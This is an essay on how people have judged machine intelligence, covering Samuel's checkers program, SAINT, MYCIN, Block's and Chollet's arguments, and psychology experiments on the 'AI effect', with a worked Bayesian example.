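Samuel, an engineer at IBM, described the program in a 1959 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*. In principle a computer could play perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game. Samuel estimated that this would involve about 10^40 choices of move, which at three billion choices a second would take 10^21 centuries. His program therefore looked only a few moves ahead, usually three, counting each player's move separately, and went further if a capture was pending. It then gave each position it had reached a score, using a formula of this kind:

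score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f is a feature of the position, such as how many more pieces the program has than its opponent or how freely its pieces can move. Each w is a weight that sets how much its feature counts.

The program scored each move by the worst position the opponent's reply could lead to, then chose the move with the highest score. Suppose the opponent can reach positions scored 6 or −2 after move A, and 1 or 2 after move B. The program plays B, because a sensible opponent would answer A with the reply that leads to −2. Programmers still call this procedure minimax.

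Samuel tried two ways of making the program learn. In one, which he called rote learning, the program stored positions it had met, with the scores it had worked out by looking ahead. When a stored position came up at the end of a later search, its score already included the results of the earlier search, so looking three moves ahead could be as good as looking six ahead. Rote learning improved the program's play in the opening and the ending but did little for the middle of the game.

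In generalization learning, the program adjusted its own weights. It scored the current position directly from the formula and then again by looking ahead. If the two scores disagreed, it treated the look-ahead score as the better estimate and changed the weights to bring the formula closer to it. It played against a copy of itself whose weights stayed fixed until the learner won, when the copy took over the new weights. Samuel supplied 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time, replacing those that seemed to make little difference with others from the reserve. He did not let it change the weight given to being ahead in pieces, because it needed a fixed measure of progress towards winning. After 28 games, he judged it a better-than-average player.

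Samuel's main claim was that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of playing time, to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features whose proper weights he did not know. A reader of the paper could follow every step of the procedure without knowing what weights it would produce. Weizenbaum's observer would have found the program harder to understand than the gomoku player, but could still have said truthfully that each procedure was comprehensible.

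Arthur Samuel's checkers program had its most famous result in the summer of 1962, when it won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM introduced as a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's best players. Nealey praised its endgame play, writing that he had "not had such competition from any human being since 1954". He also mentioned that he had passed up several chances to draw.

One game is weak evidence of strength, and the program later lost all four games of a 1965 match by post against Walter Hellman, the world champion. Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist whose team built the much stronger checkers program Chinook, argued in his 1997 book *One Jump Ahead* that IBM had oversold Nealey, who was not among the leading players. Schaeffer also complained that people had exaggerated the win over the years until many believed that computers had mastered checkers.

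Schaeffer gave the program less credit because he thought it had played less well than people said, which has nothing to do with the AI effect. He would presumably have given it more credit if it had beaten Hellman. McCorduck's chorus of critics had a different complaint, which no number of wins would have answered. She did not say in her remark what they had thought about checkers before a computer played it, so nobody can check whether they had changed their minds.

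Samuel himself was one sceptic. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *Science* that learning machines could exceed their designers' limits and develop strategies their programmers had not foreseen. Samuel published a reply in the same journal a few months later, with the word "refutation" in its title. He wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". In his view, any intentions it seemed to have were the programmer's, or followed from the programmer's by rules the programmer had laid down. He argued that its conclusions were only the logical consequences of the program and the data, and so were not really the machine's own.

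Samuel's objection was based on where the behaviour came from, so it would apply equally to a program of any complexity, whereas Weizenbaum's observer loses interest because the procedures are simple. Samuel's reply also shows that an AI expert could refuse to credit a machine with a mind without going through the sequence Weizenbaum described. Samuel had known how his program worked from the beginning, so he was never disillusioned, and he published the denial two years before the Nealey game.

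He did give machines some credit. In the 1959 paper, he described his aim as getting a computer to behave in a way that people would call learning if they saw it in a human or an animal, and he was happy to report that the program had outplayed him. He denied that machines had will or thought, which suggests that anyone counting him among the experts who gave machines too little credit should specify which abilities they mean.

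### SAINT and first-year calculus

For his doctoral thesis at MIT in 1961, James Slagle wrote SAINT (Symbolic Automatic INTegrator), a program that solved problems in integration. One could always say that games like checkers had never been a serious test, but integration was a subject that universities examined. Integrating an expression means finding a function whose rate of change the expression describes. Differentiation, the reverse operation, follows fixed rules that a student can apply without much thought. Integration, at least as first-year students learn it, involves looking at the expression, guessing which trick might simplify it, and going back if the guess was bad.

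SAINT first compared a problem with a table of 26 standard forms with known answers. If none matched, it tried eight transformations that are nearly always worth making, such as moving a constant outside the integral or splitting a sum into separate integrals. It then tried ten kinds of heuristic transformation, most of them changes of variable, which might help or make matters worse. Each one turned the problem into one or more new integrals, and since the program could try several on the same problem, it soon had a branching tree of integrals to work on next.

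Slagle's program had a crude way of choosing which integral to work on next. It estimated the difficulty of each integral by how deeply its functions were nested, so that the sine of x counted as easier than the sine of the logarithm of x². It then worked on whichever integral it rated easiest.

One of Slagle's examples was

∫ x⁴ / (1 − x²)^(5/2) dx

The program replaced x with sin y, which turned the problem into ∫ sin⁴y / cos⁴y dy. From there it had three possibilities. It could rewrite the expression as tan⁴y, rewrite it as 1/cot⁴y, or substitute z = tan(y/2), which gives the forbidding

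∫ 32z⁴ / ((1 + z²)(1 − z²)⁴) dz

It took up tan⁴y. Substituting z = tan y gave ∫ z⁴/(1 + z²) dz, and dividing out the fraction split this into the integrals of z², −1 and 1/(1 + z²). The program could solve all three, and by reversing the substitutions it recovered the answer in terms of x:

arcsin x + ⅓ tan³(arcsin x) − tan(arcsin x)

SAINT chose its next step by comparing how difficult a few expressions looked. A student who made the same choices in an examination would seem to have seen where the problem was going.

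Slagle tested the program on 86 problems, 54 of them from final examinations in freshman calculus at MIT. It solved 84 of the 86, including 52 of the 54 examination problems. He put its performance at about the level of a good college freshman. The comparison is fair, although the examinations also covered other material and a person had to type in the integrals.

SAINT began to lose credit after Joel Moses, also at MIT, completed a better program, SIN, in 1967. SIN solved most of SAINT's problems in less than a second each. It analysed each expression, selected a suitable method and applied it, with very little trial and error. This showed that trying one trick after another, the part of SAINT that most resembled a student at work, was largely unnecessary.

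Minsky, who had supervised Slagle's thesis, came close to saying that integration takes less intelligence than people had thought. In a 1982 essay, *Why People Think Computers Can't*, he recalled that a program had earned an A on an MIT calculus exam in 1961, years before researchers could get one to do what a small child does with building blocks. He concluded that much expert adult thinking is basically simpler than children's ordinary play. Unlike McCorduck's remark about checkers, this is a named expert's judgment with a stated reason, and it lowers the standing of the ability itself, as the AI effect requires.

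Minsky's reasoning differs from that of Weizenbaum's observer, who thinks "I could have written that". Minsky compared calculus with stacking blocks, and found by trying to program both that stacking blocks was harder. He also applied his discount to people. If integration is simpler than it looks, then a freshman who gets an A in calculus has also done something simpler than it looks, whereas Weizenbaum's observer lowers his opinion only of the program. Minsky was also arguing in that essay that computers could think, so he can hardly have been defending human dignity against them.

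### Medical advice with the source hidden

Everyone who judged Samuel's and Slagle's programs knew that they were judging a machine. In 1979, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published a blinded evaluation by Victor Yu and colleagues, in which the judges did not know which answers came from a machine. The program was MYCIN, which Stanford researchers had built during the 1970s to advise physicians on treating serious infections.

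MYCIN worked from several hundred rules that its builders had drawn up with specialists. Under one rule, if a bacterium stained gram-positive, was round and grew in chains, there was suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.7 on a scale up to 1, that it was a streptococcus. The program started from the question it had to answer, looked for rules that would settle it, and asked the physician for the facts those rules required. It then recommended drugs and doses.

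Yu and colleagues collected ten prescriptions for each of ten cases of meningitis. One came from MYCIN and one was the treatment the patient had received. The other eight came from five Stanford faculty members who specialized in infectious diseases, a research fellow in the same field, a resident and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all the prescriptions without knowing who or what had written them. Each judge first decided how he would treat the patient, then classed every prescription as equivalent to his own, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable.

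The judges found MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable in 65 per cent of their ratings, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for the five faculty specialists, 57.5 per cent for the treatments that patients had actually received, and 30 per cent for the student's prescriptions. Eight judges rated ten prescriptions from each source, so MYCIN led the best faculty specialist by two ratings out of 80. That is too little to show that the program was better, but the study is good evidence that it prescribed about as well as the specialists on these ten cases. The low figures for every source also show that experts often disagreed with each other, which would have been easy to miss if they had judged the program alone.

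Yu and colleagues hid the source of each prescription to get a fair rating of MYCIN's competence, and they got one. Their study cannot show whether, or by how much, the judges would have rated MYCIN lower if they had known it was a computer, because no group of judges rated the same prescriptions with the sources marked. Judges in an earlier evaluation, on infections of the blood, did know that they were assessing a program, but the cases and questions were different, so comparing the two sets of results would not measure the effect of knowing.

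MYCIN never went into routine clinical use, but that is little evidence of what physicians thought of its intelligence. A hospital could have thought highly of its advice and still had ample reason not to use it. A physician had to type in the answers to a long series of questions, on a terminal connected to a large research computer that had no link to the patient's records. The program covered only a few kinds of infection, and nobody knew who would be liable if it made a mistake. Any one of these problems would have kept a program out of the wards in 1979.

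MYCIN also complicates the idea that explanation destroys credit. A physician could ask the program why it wanted a fact or how it had reached a conclusion, and it would print the relevant rules in English. Its builders thought doctors would not accept its advice without this feature. When Randy Teach and Edward Shortliffe surveyed physicians in 1981 about what they wanted from such programs, the ability to explain advice came at or near the top of the list. The physicians wanted to see the workings so they could decide whether to rely on the result. A doctor who read MYCIN's rule about streptococci might well have thought "I could have written that" and trusted the program more for it. However, trusting advice is different from admiring the mind behind it, and the survey did not cover admiration.

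*Defending humankind* (2023) made the comparison that the MYCIN study lacked, but for art. Its experiments showed people the same artwork under different labels, and people liked it less when it was labeled as AI-made. They also thought it less creative and felt less awe, and the difference was greater among those who believed that only humans can be creative. So a label alone can reduce the credit people give a machine, even when nobody explains how it did the work.

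Someone who learned in 1960 that a computer played checkers usually learned something about how it did so at about the same time. If he then said "that's not thinking", we can't tell from the anecdotes whether he was reacting to the method, as Weizenbaum and Minsky supposed, or only to the fact that the player was a machine. Art may also be a special case, since people often care who made a picture and why, whereas a patient with meningitis mainly wants the right drug.

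### What people call essentially human

In 2023 Santoro and Monin, two psychologists then at Stanford, published the best-known experiments under the name "AI effect", which address a slightly different question. They suspected that people treat AI as a rival group and respond to its successes by changing their criteria for being human. The idea came from reactions to AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's leading Go players. Santoro told Simmons (2023), in *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, that people discussing such milestones often sounded defensive and would drift towards talking about what AI could not yet do.

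Researchers drew up a list of 20 human attributes. Ten were things machines could also do to some extent, such as using logic and language, remembering things and recognizing faces. The other ten seemed distinctive to humans, and included having a sense of humour, being moral, holding beliefs and feeling love. The researchers then asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. The respondents rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones, so the division matched what people already thought.

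In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article, half about an artificial intelligence revolution and half about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who read about trees did.

Santoro and Monin had also predicted that readers of the AI article would give lower ratings to the shared attributes, but they did not. Santoro told Simmons that participants did not treat logic as any less central to being human just because machines had overtaken people at it.

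Three further experiments tested other explanations. One checked whether thinking of any non-human thing in human terms would produce the same result, and another whether participants were simply giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the last, the researchers only mentioned that AI was advancing, without an article, and the ratings of distinctive attributes rose again. The five studies, including the preliminary survey, involved 5,111 people. A result repeated several times with samples this large is unlikely to be a fluke, although the same two researchers ran every study with the same basic list. In their summary for other psychologists, Santoro and Monin report the direction of the shift but not its size, and with thousands of participants even a small difference in ratings can be statistically reliable.

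If people stop valuing an ability once machines have it, the ratings for logic, memory and language should have dropped, but they did not. People did give more weight to abilities that machines lacked. This supports the broader suspicion that news about AI changes how people describe themselves, but not the historical claim that checkers or calculus lost standing once machines could do them.

The experiment does not refute that story either, because it measured something else. Someone can regard logic as essential to being human and still deny that a machine doing logic is intelligent, which is roughly the position of McCorduck's critics. The participants also read only one article, whereas opinions about checkers had years to change. The researchers varied whether people heard about advances in AI, but not whether they learned how a program worked, so they did not test the step on which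 Weizenbaum's sequence depends, from "how did it do that?" to "I could have written that".

No experiment from the symbolic era directly tested whether people gave a program less credit once they knew how it worked. Such a test would ask people how much intelligence a task takes, show them a program doing it well, explain the method to half of them, and then ask everyone again. The available evidence is Weizenbaum's two accounts of a typical observer, Minsky's talks, McCorduck's recollection of the critics, and many jokes. These witnesses knew the field well and broadly agree, so the reaction was probably common enough for insiders to recognize it. But most of them built programs or wrote about those who did, and such people notice when the work gets too little credit. We cannot tell from their accounts what share of observers reacted this way, or how many of those had ever thought that the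 task took intelligence.

More recent experiments do not all suggest defensiveness. *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2024) found that after exposure to large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, people rated their own minds more highly and considered the attributes of mind less unique to humans. This need not contradict the earlier result, since an attribute can become more essential to being human while seeming less exclusive to humans. But people trying to defend human distinctiveness against machines would be unlikely to concede that others might share these attributes.

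The kind of machine may also matter. In the experiments in *AI-induced dehumanization*, contact with humanlike machines lowered people's judgments of how human other people were towards the machines' level. Participants contrasted humans with machines when the machines had abilities incompatible with being human. Samuel's program, which chose its moves by adding up weighted features, seems far more likely to prompt this contrast than ELIZA, which answered in English and asked about the user's mother.

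## Why one way of judging machines can err in both directions

In a section of his 1948 report called "Intelligence as an Emotional Concept", Turing wrote that one person may consider an object intelligent while another, who has found out its rules, does not. He left open which of them is right. People have "little temptation to imagine intelligence" in a thing, he wrote, if they can explain and predict what it does or if it seems to have little underlying plan. He also described the opposite temptation in the report, writing that playing chess against a machine gave a definite feeling of "pitting one's wits against something alive".

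Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, concludes that Turing foresaw both effects, and uses this to explain why Turing wanted the judges in his imitation game to be average people who should "not be expert about machines". Gonçalves thinks Turing expected experts to explain away any intelligence they saw in a machine. He calls the AI effect the "conceptual dual" of the ELIZA effect. He also suggests Turing wanted ordinary judges because their verdict would show that public opinion about machines had changed.

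Turing clearly knew about both reactions. It is less certain that he thought the experts were mistaken. He wrote that people who can explain a thing are not tempted to "imagine" intelligence in it, which is compatible with their being right. He may also have kept experts out simply because they would know which questions trip machines up.

Using lay judges helps keep the test from rejecting intelligent machines but makes it more likely to accept mindless ones. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block objected in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that human judges may be "unfairly chauvinist" towards an intelligent machine that thinks in a machinelike way, and "overly liberal" towards a cleverly engineered mindless one. He gave ELIZA as an example of a mindless program that fools people. He thought it silly to let the nature of intelligence depend on how gullible the interrogators are.

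Gonçalves argues that Turing never meant to admit programs like ELIZA. In a 1951 lecture, Turing said that arranging a machine's education so that it automatically built itself into a form chosen in advance would be "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man inside. That would rule out ELIZA, whose stock phrases Weizenbaum wrote himself. But the judges cannot enforce such a rule, because they see only typed answers. A separate expert has to examine how the programmers made the machine.

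### A worked example

A small calculation shows how one way of reasoning can produce both errors. Suppose a user has a good conversation with a program and wonders whether it understands her. All the numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Imagine 1,000 such programs, of which 100 understand. Before the user types anything, the probability that her program understands her is 0.1. A program that understands produces a good conversation nine times out of ten, so 90 of the 100 would produce one.

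How strongly a good conversation suggests understanding depends on how many of the 900 programs without understanding can also converse well. The user assumes that each has a 0.05 chance of doing so, which gives 45 programs. Together with the 90 that understand and converse well, that makes 135, so she puts the probability that a program that converses well understands at 90 out of 135, or 0.67. If the true chance is 0.6, then 540 of the 900 converse well, and the correct probability is 90 out of 630, or 0.14.

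This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. With U for understanding and G for a good conversation, it reads:

P(U given G) = P(U) × P(G given U) / [P(U) × P(G given U) + P(not U) × P(G given not U)]

The user's arithmetic is correct, but one of her numbers, P(G given not U), is wrong. Someone who has never heard of keywords and stock replies has no good way to estimate that probability. Her error inflates the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The true ratio is 0.9 to 0.6, or 1.5, but her numbers make it 18.

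The chance that a program succeeds without understanding also depends on how the user behaves, and DOCTOR's users cooperated. A suspicious interrogator might cut that chance to 0.05. If programs that understand still succeeded nine times out of ten, the probability that a successful program understands would be 0.67. A user who reaches that figure after a friendly chat has in effect treated the chat as a hard examination.

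Now suppose an expert starts from the correct figure of 0.14 and reads the program's rules. He finds that he can explain every reply, and concludes that the program understands nothing. He has assumed that nobody could explain a program that did understand, but an intelligent program might be explicable too. If experts can explain half the programs of each kind, then among the explicable programs that converse well, 45 understand and 270 do not. In that case, being able to explain the program leaves the probability that it understands at 0.14.

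The particular method the expert finds may be strong evidence about whether a program understands. Suppose it is keyword matching, and that among programs that converse well, 80 per cent of those without understanding use it but only 20 per cent of those with understanding do. That leaves 432 programs without understanding and 18 with it, so the probability of understanding is 18 out of 450, or 0.04. The expert is right to lower his estimate from 0.14 to this figure, because keyword matching is four times as common among programs without understanding as among those with it.

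The expert might once have been a lay user whose estimate was 0.67. From reading the rules, he would learn how easily a program can converse well without understanding, which would correct his estimate to 0.14. He would also gain evidence about this program's method, which would lower it to 0.04. An observer would see his belief collapse as soon as he learned how the program worked, exactly as in Weizenbaum's account of explaining a program away, even though he had reasoned correctly throughout. A large fall in credit is therefore not in itself a sign of bias.

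The user who reached 0.67 and the expert who went straight to zero made the same mistake of noticing that the evidence fitted a conclusion without asking how well it fitted the alternative. The user overlooked programs that converse well without understanding, and the expert overlooked programs that understand even though someone can explain how they work.

### Whether the method should count

The fall to 0.04 depends on the assumption that a program's method is relevant to whether it understands. One could instead hold that anything that responds sensibly in every situation is intelligent, whatever goes on inside it. Block wrote his paper mainly to refute that view.

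Block started from the fact that a person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, though enormous. He imagined programmers listing every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible, perhaps by deciding what his Aunt Bertha would say to each remark. The machine stores this list. When someone types a sentence, it randomly picks a conversation that begins with that sentence and prints the next line. When the person answers, it picks from the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. The machine would reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster" because all the intelligence it displayed was that of its programmers.

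One objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Block quotes an estimate of 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. There would then be 10^1500 possible hour-long conversations of a hundred sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

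That reply is good enough for his purpose, but it limits how much the argument can help someone judging a real machine. No real program could work by looking up whole conversations from such a list, so if a program answered any question sensibly for an hour, its judges could rule out this method without looking inside. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed defining intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly without such an explosion of possibilities. Block answered that this conceded his point, because the definition set a condition on what happens inside the machine.

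Another objection is that Block had simply given "intelligent" a new meaning. He answered with the story of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones uses each grandmaster's moves against the other, a trick he read about in a comic book. Anyone who learned this would stop thinking him a genius, without changing what they mean by the word.

Samuel had argued that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in, which would mean that any intelligence a machine shows belongs to its programmers. Block rejected this as too sweeping. If designers gave a machine general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, he wrote, the intelligence it then showed would be its own, just as people's intelligence is their own even though their parents helped to produce it. His imaginary machine is different because one of its programmers has already thought of every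 clever pun it prints.

Block also did not think that a machine must work as people do to be intelligent. He argued that if we met Martians who traded with us, wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent because we found that their minds worked differently. He concluded only that some methods are too simple to count as intelligent. He said that these methods lack "richness" of processing, but admitted that he wished he could say more about what that was. This makes his argument hard to apply to programs between the extremes. DOCTOR could produce a reply that nobody had written out in full, such as "What makes you think I blorp you", but it did so in a few very simple steps. Block was sure that DOCTOR had no intelligence, but he had no measure to settle whether Samuel's checkers player had any.

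*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argues that the imaginary machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If that is right, a judge who is unsure should study more of what the machine says before asking to see its rules.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, applied a similar idea to McCorduck's complaint about the critics of checkers programs. He thought the complaint confused intelligence with its products. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and could have used it to learn other things. A chess program may have no such ability, because its programmers did the learning. In the calculation above, the chance of playing good chess without general intelligence is close to zero for people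 and high for programs. Someone who applies the human figure to a program repeats the mistake of the user who put her chance at 0.05.

Chollet's main example is a 1973 paper in which the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell said that chess involved planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Chollet argued that this is true of humans, but that a machine can play well without any of these abilities. He overstated this slightly, because a program that uses minimax does evaluate positions, but he was right about learning. He gives Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an example of a system made up entirely of knowledge its builders put into it.

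Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and the amount of experience it needed. He argued that developers can give a system as much skill as they like by adding built-in knowledge or data. Suppose a program stores a vast number of video-game situations, each with a good move, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough data it could master any such game, but it could handle almost nothing else. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players. Within days of its opening to the public, people who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

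By this standard, SAINT deserves almost no credit for its work on calculus exams, because Slagle supplied its table of answers and all its transformations. Samuel's program deserves slightly more because it improved with practice, but it learned only how to weigh features Samuel had given it, and only for checkers.

Chollet's definition also has problems. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that "learning" refers to different things in people and in machines, and that a measure of learning efficiency wrongly assumes that a learner improves at a constant rate. Chollet published a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to go with his definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles instead of intelligence.

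### When a changed standard is a correction

Block and Chollet give good reasons for sometimes discounting a program because of its method. But a critic can find fault with any method. One who says that checkers takes thought until a program plays it, and then says the same of calculus and chess, is not applying a real standard, because no machine could ever pass.

The calculation makes this complaint more exact. Of the 1,000 programs, 630 converse well, and the probability that each of these understands rises from 0.1 to 0.14. The other 370 converse badly, and since only 10 of them understand, the probability for each falls to about 0.03. Weighted by how often each result occurs, the two probabilities average exactly 0.1. Under Bayes' rule, this average always equals the starting probability, so anyone who would think less of a program for failing a test must think at least slightly better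 of it for passing. A critic who would have counted a loss at checkers against Samuel's program is therefore inconsistent in giving it no credit for winning.

People can still have good reason to change a standard after a machine succeeds, because the success may show that the task was a poor test. Newell's list was a reasonable guess about chess in 1973, and people needed a working machine to see how much of the list a good player could do without. But this excuse gets weaker each time a critic uses it. A critic who has been wrong about checkers, calculus and chess has grounds to suspect that the next test is poor too, and should say so before a machine passes it.

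Gonçalves recounts that Turing was content to use chess as a first test of machine intelligence until 1949, when Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi objected that it was unimpressive because it was bound by rules. Turing's critics demanded that a machine master human language instead. No computer played good chess in 1949, so they cannot have been reacting to a machine's success. Their objections are a counterexample to Krašovec's claim that people never say a task needs no intelligence until a machine has done it.

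People are right to lower their opinion of a machine when they learn something about its method that would be less likely if the machine had the ability. They should lower it only as far as that evidence justifies, and they should apply the same discount to a person who did the task in the same way. They are biased if they lower it when all they have learned is that a machine did the task, or that somebody can explain how. Minsky's lower opinion of calculus passes this test because he had a reason for it that applied to students too.

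Judges can also break the rule about equal treatment by overestimating people. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for judging nonhumans against an inflated picture of human ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of requiring near-perfect grammar from a neural network before crediting it with humanlike competence, while excusing people's slips. The blinded study of MYCIN avoided this by having the judges rate the specialists in the same way as MYCIN.

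### Measuring machines by human minds

Krašovec offers a psychological explanation of both effects. He argues that people experience their own intelligence as self-awareness, so they cannot intuitively imagine intelligence without self-awareness and judge machines on both together. They admire a machine because it seems to have a humanlike mind (the ELIZA effect) or dismiss it because it doesn't seem to have one (the AI effect).

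He bases this on neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory. In this theory, the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, which helps it predict what the person and others will do. The model leaves out the physical processes, so awareness feels like something immaterial inside the head. People readily attribute the same thing to others, including puppets, which audiences treat as aware despite knowing they are not.

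Krašovec thinks that early chatbots worked like puppet shows. Users could enjoy treating ELIZA as aware without really believing it was, because they were sure it was not intelligent. A truly intelligent machine removes this safeguard. If people admit that the machine is intelligent, they intuitively feel that it must also be aware, which they are sure is false. They escape the contradiction by denying that it is intelligent.

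Graziano's theory supports only part of this. Blackmore (2019), in *Review of Rethinking Consciousness*, describes it as addressing how and why people attribute consciousness to others and to themselves. Graziano concedes in *We Are Machines That Claim to Be Conscious* that the theory "does not easily pin down" what awareness is. He set out to explain how a machine comes to claim that it is conscious. Krašovec's argument also depends on the claim that people cannot separate intelligence from awareness, which Krašovec does not test. There is some evidence against that claim. The people Santoro and Monin surveyed judged machines to be much closer to humans at logic than at love, so they seem to have separated thinking from feeling fairly easily.

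Krašovec's evidence comes from Go. Before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, commentators said the game required creative intuition. Afterwards the writer James Bridle grouped Go with chess as a narrow kind of puzzle, and Meredith Broussard, another critic of AI, wrote that AlphaGo was not intelligent because "It has no consciousness". Broussard's remark fits the explanation very well. But the earlier opinion Krašovec cites comes from other writers, so he does not show that either critic changed their mind.

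A third critic, Kate Crawford, attributed AlphaGo's success to statistical analysis of millions of games. Krašovec replied that billions of neurons fired in Lee Sedol's brain, and nobody thinks that makes his play unintelligent. This is a fair answer to anyone who believes that a physical process cannot be intelligent, but not to Chollet, who would object that AlphaGo needed a great deal of experience, millions of games, to learn one skill.

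Krašovec's definition of intelligence is hard to reconcile with his account of the AI effect. He defines intelligence as the ability to make autonomous decisions suited to an environment the system senses, and says that symbolic AI was unintelligent because it only applied preset rules. On that definition, critics who said "that's not thinking" about a rule-following program were right. Yet he introduces the AI effect with McCorduck's remark about those same critics, and defines the effect as a mistake. He also dismisses symbolic programs for their method, much as Crawford dismisses AlphaGo. His explanation may fit some recent critics of machine learning, but he cannot easily use it to show that anyone in the symbolic era gave machines too little credit.

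Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, also think that people rely too much on the human case, but their argument does not depend on a theory of awareness. They define anthropomorphic bias as attributing human qualities to a machine without good reason. Anthropocentric bias is holding a machine to human standards without good reason, and refusing to consider that it might have a real ability that differs from ours.

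They describe two forms of anthropocentric bias in judgments of large language models. One, which they call auxiliary oversight, is assuming that a failure always shows a lack of ability, when something incidental may have caused it. In one comparison, people did better than language models at making verbs agree with distant subjects in complicated sentences. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as the people or better.

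The same problem arises in a dispute over letter-string puzzles, the kind of analogy that Hofstadter's group had worked on. Language models matched or beat the average person at these puzzles, then did worse when researchers shuffled the order of the alphabet. Two researchers concluded that the models had no general ability to make analogies. Others replied that the shuffled puzzles required counting, which those models did badly, so the failure might have had little to do with analogy.

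The other form, mechanistic chauvinism, assumes that a machine lacks real ability if it succeeds by a method people do not use. Millière and Rathkopf compare a program that has memorized a giant table of sums with one that has learned a general procedure for addition unlike the human one. Like Block, they would deny that the first program can really add, but they would not deny this of the second. In the symbolic era, a mechanistic chauvinist would have had to prefer SAINT, which worked more like a student, to SIN, which was the better program.

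The proposed remedy includes looking inside the machine, which can raise its credit as well as lower it. Researchers examined a small network trained to do clock arithmetic and found that it had already formed a general procedure while leftover memorized answers were still spoiling its test results. If the expert in the worked example had found a method four times as likely to appear in a machine that understands as in one that doesn't, his estimate of the probability that the machine understands would have risen from 0.14 to 0.40.

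This approach can also be too generous, since a machine's defenders can blame any failure on something incidental, just as a critic can object to any method. Millière and Rathkopf want evidence for each such excuse, for example that the machine succeeds without the obstacle. They also warn that a mechanism inside a network can look impressive but contribute very little to what the network does.

### How far the two effects are opposites

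*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls anthropomorphism and the dismissal of unfamiliar abilities "two opposite errors". Krašovec likewise places the ELIZA effect and the AI effect at opposite ends of one spectrum. These descriptions are accurate when both errors concern the same ability in the same program. For example, if the evidence supports a 0.14 probability that a program understands, an estimate of 0.67 is too high and zero is too low.

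The two effects often concern different abilities. Hofstadter's customer attributes gratitude to a cash machine, while McCorduck's critic denies that a checkers program thinks. These views are compatible, so each person might accept the other's. Someone can also give a single machine too much credit for one ability and too little for another. A patient might believe that MYCIN cared about her recovery but refuse to accept that its prescriptions were as good as a specialist's.

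The effects can also arise at different times. A first impression is enough for the ELIZA effect, while the AI effect involves a change in judgment over time. Weizenbaum's observer might therefore show either one, depending on when somebody asked him about the program.

The two effects also differ in what people change their minds about. A DOCTOR user who feels understood has formed an opinion of the program, without necessarily changing her idea of what understanding involves. A person who decides that checkers never took much thought has changed his opinion of the game. Showing the DOCTOR user the script might correct her mistake. Showing someone how a checkers program works would not help if he is wrong about checkers, since he may already know exactly how the program works.

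## Who gave machines too much credit and who gave too little, 1956 to 1988

Lay people are usually said to have given machines too much credit and experts too little. Most lay people in the 1960s had never used a computer and knew about them mainly from the press, which had been calling them brains since 1946. In February of that year the US Army showed reporters ENIAC, a room-sized electronic calculator for working out the paths of artillery shells, and the Philadelphia Evening Bulletin ran the headline "30-Ton Electronic Brain at U. of P. Thinks Faster than Einstein".

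### What the public believed

Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, examined 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles about the ENIAC computer, relying mainly on their headlines. The articles repeatedly presented it as a brain or a robot, and as intelligent, infallible or conscious. People who knew the machine objected. John Mauchly, one of its two inventors, told a high school student who had written to him about an algebra problem that a calculating machine "doesn't know how to do algebra, but only arithmetic". When the London Times called ENIAC an electronic brain, the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had tested it, complained in a letter, which the paper printed under a headline that called the term misleading.

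Mauchly and Hartree gave ENIAC much less credit than the headlines did, and they were right. It did arithmetic in whatever order people had set up for it. An expert who denies that a machine thinks underrates it only if it does think, so these denials don't support the usual view that experts give machines too little credit.

Careful newspaper readers could have learned this too, because the New York Journal-American article that announced a "robot brain" also reported the War Department's caution that ENIAC did not replace original human thinking. Martin argues that the headlines still shaped public opinion for decades. Her evidence for what the public believed is a series of surveys, the earliest from 1963.

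In that survey, interviewers read statements about computers to about 3,000 American adults and asked whether they agreed. Robert S. Lee reported the findings in *Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution* in 1970. He had already written about the computer's public image in the December 1966 issue of the trade magazine Datamation, which reported public unease about the computer's "purported ability to think".

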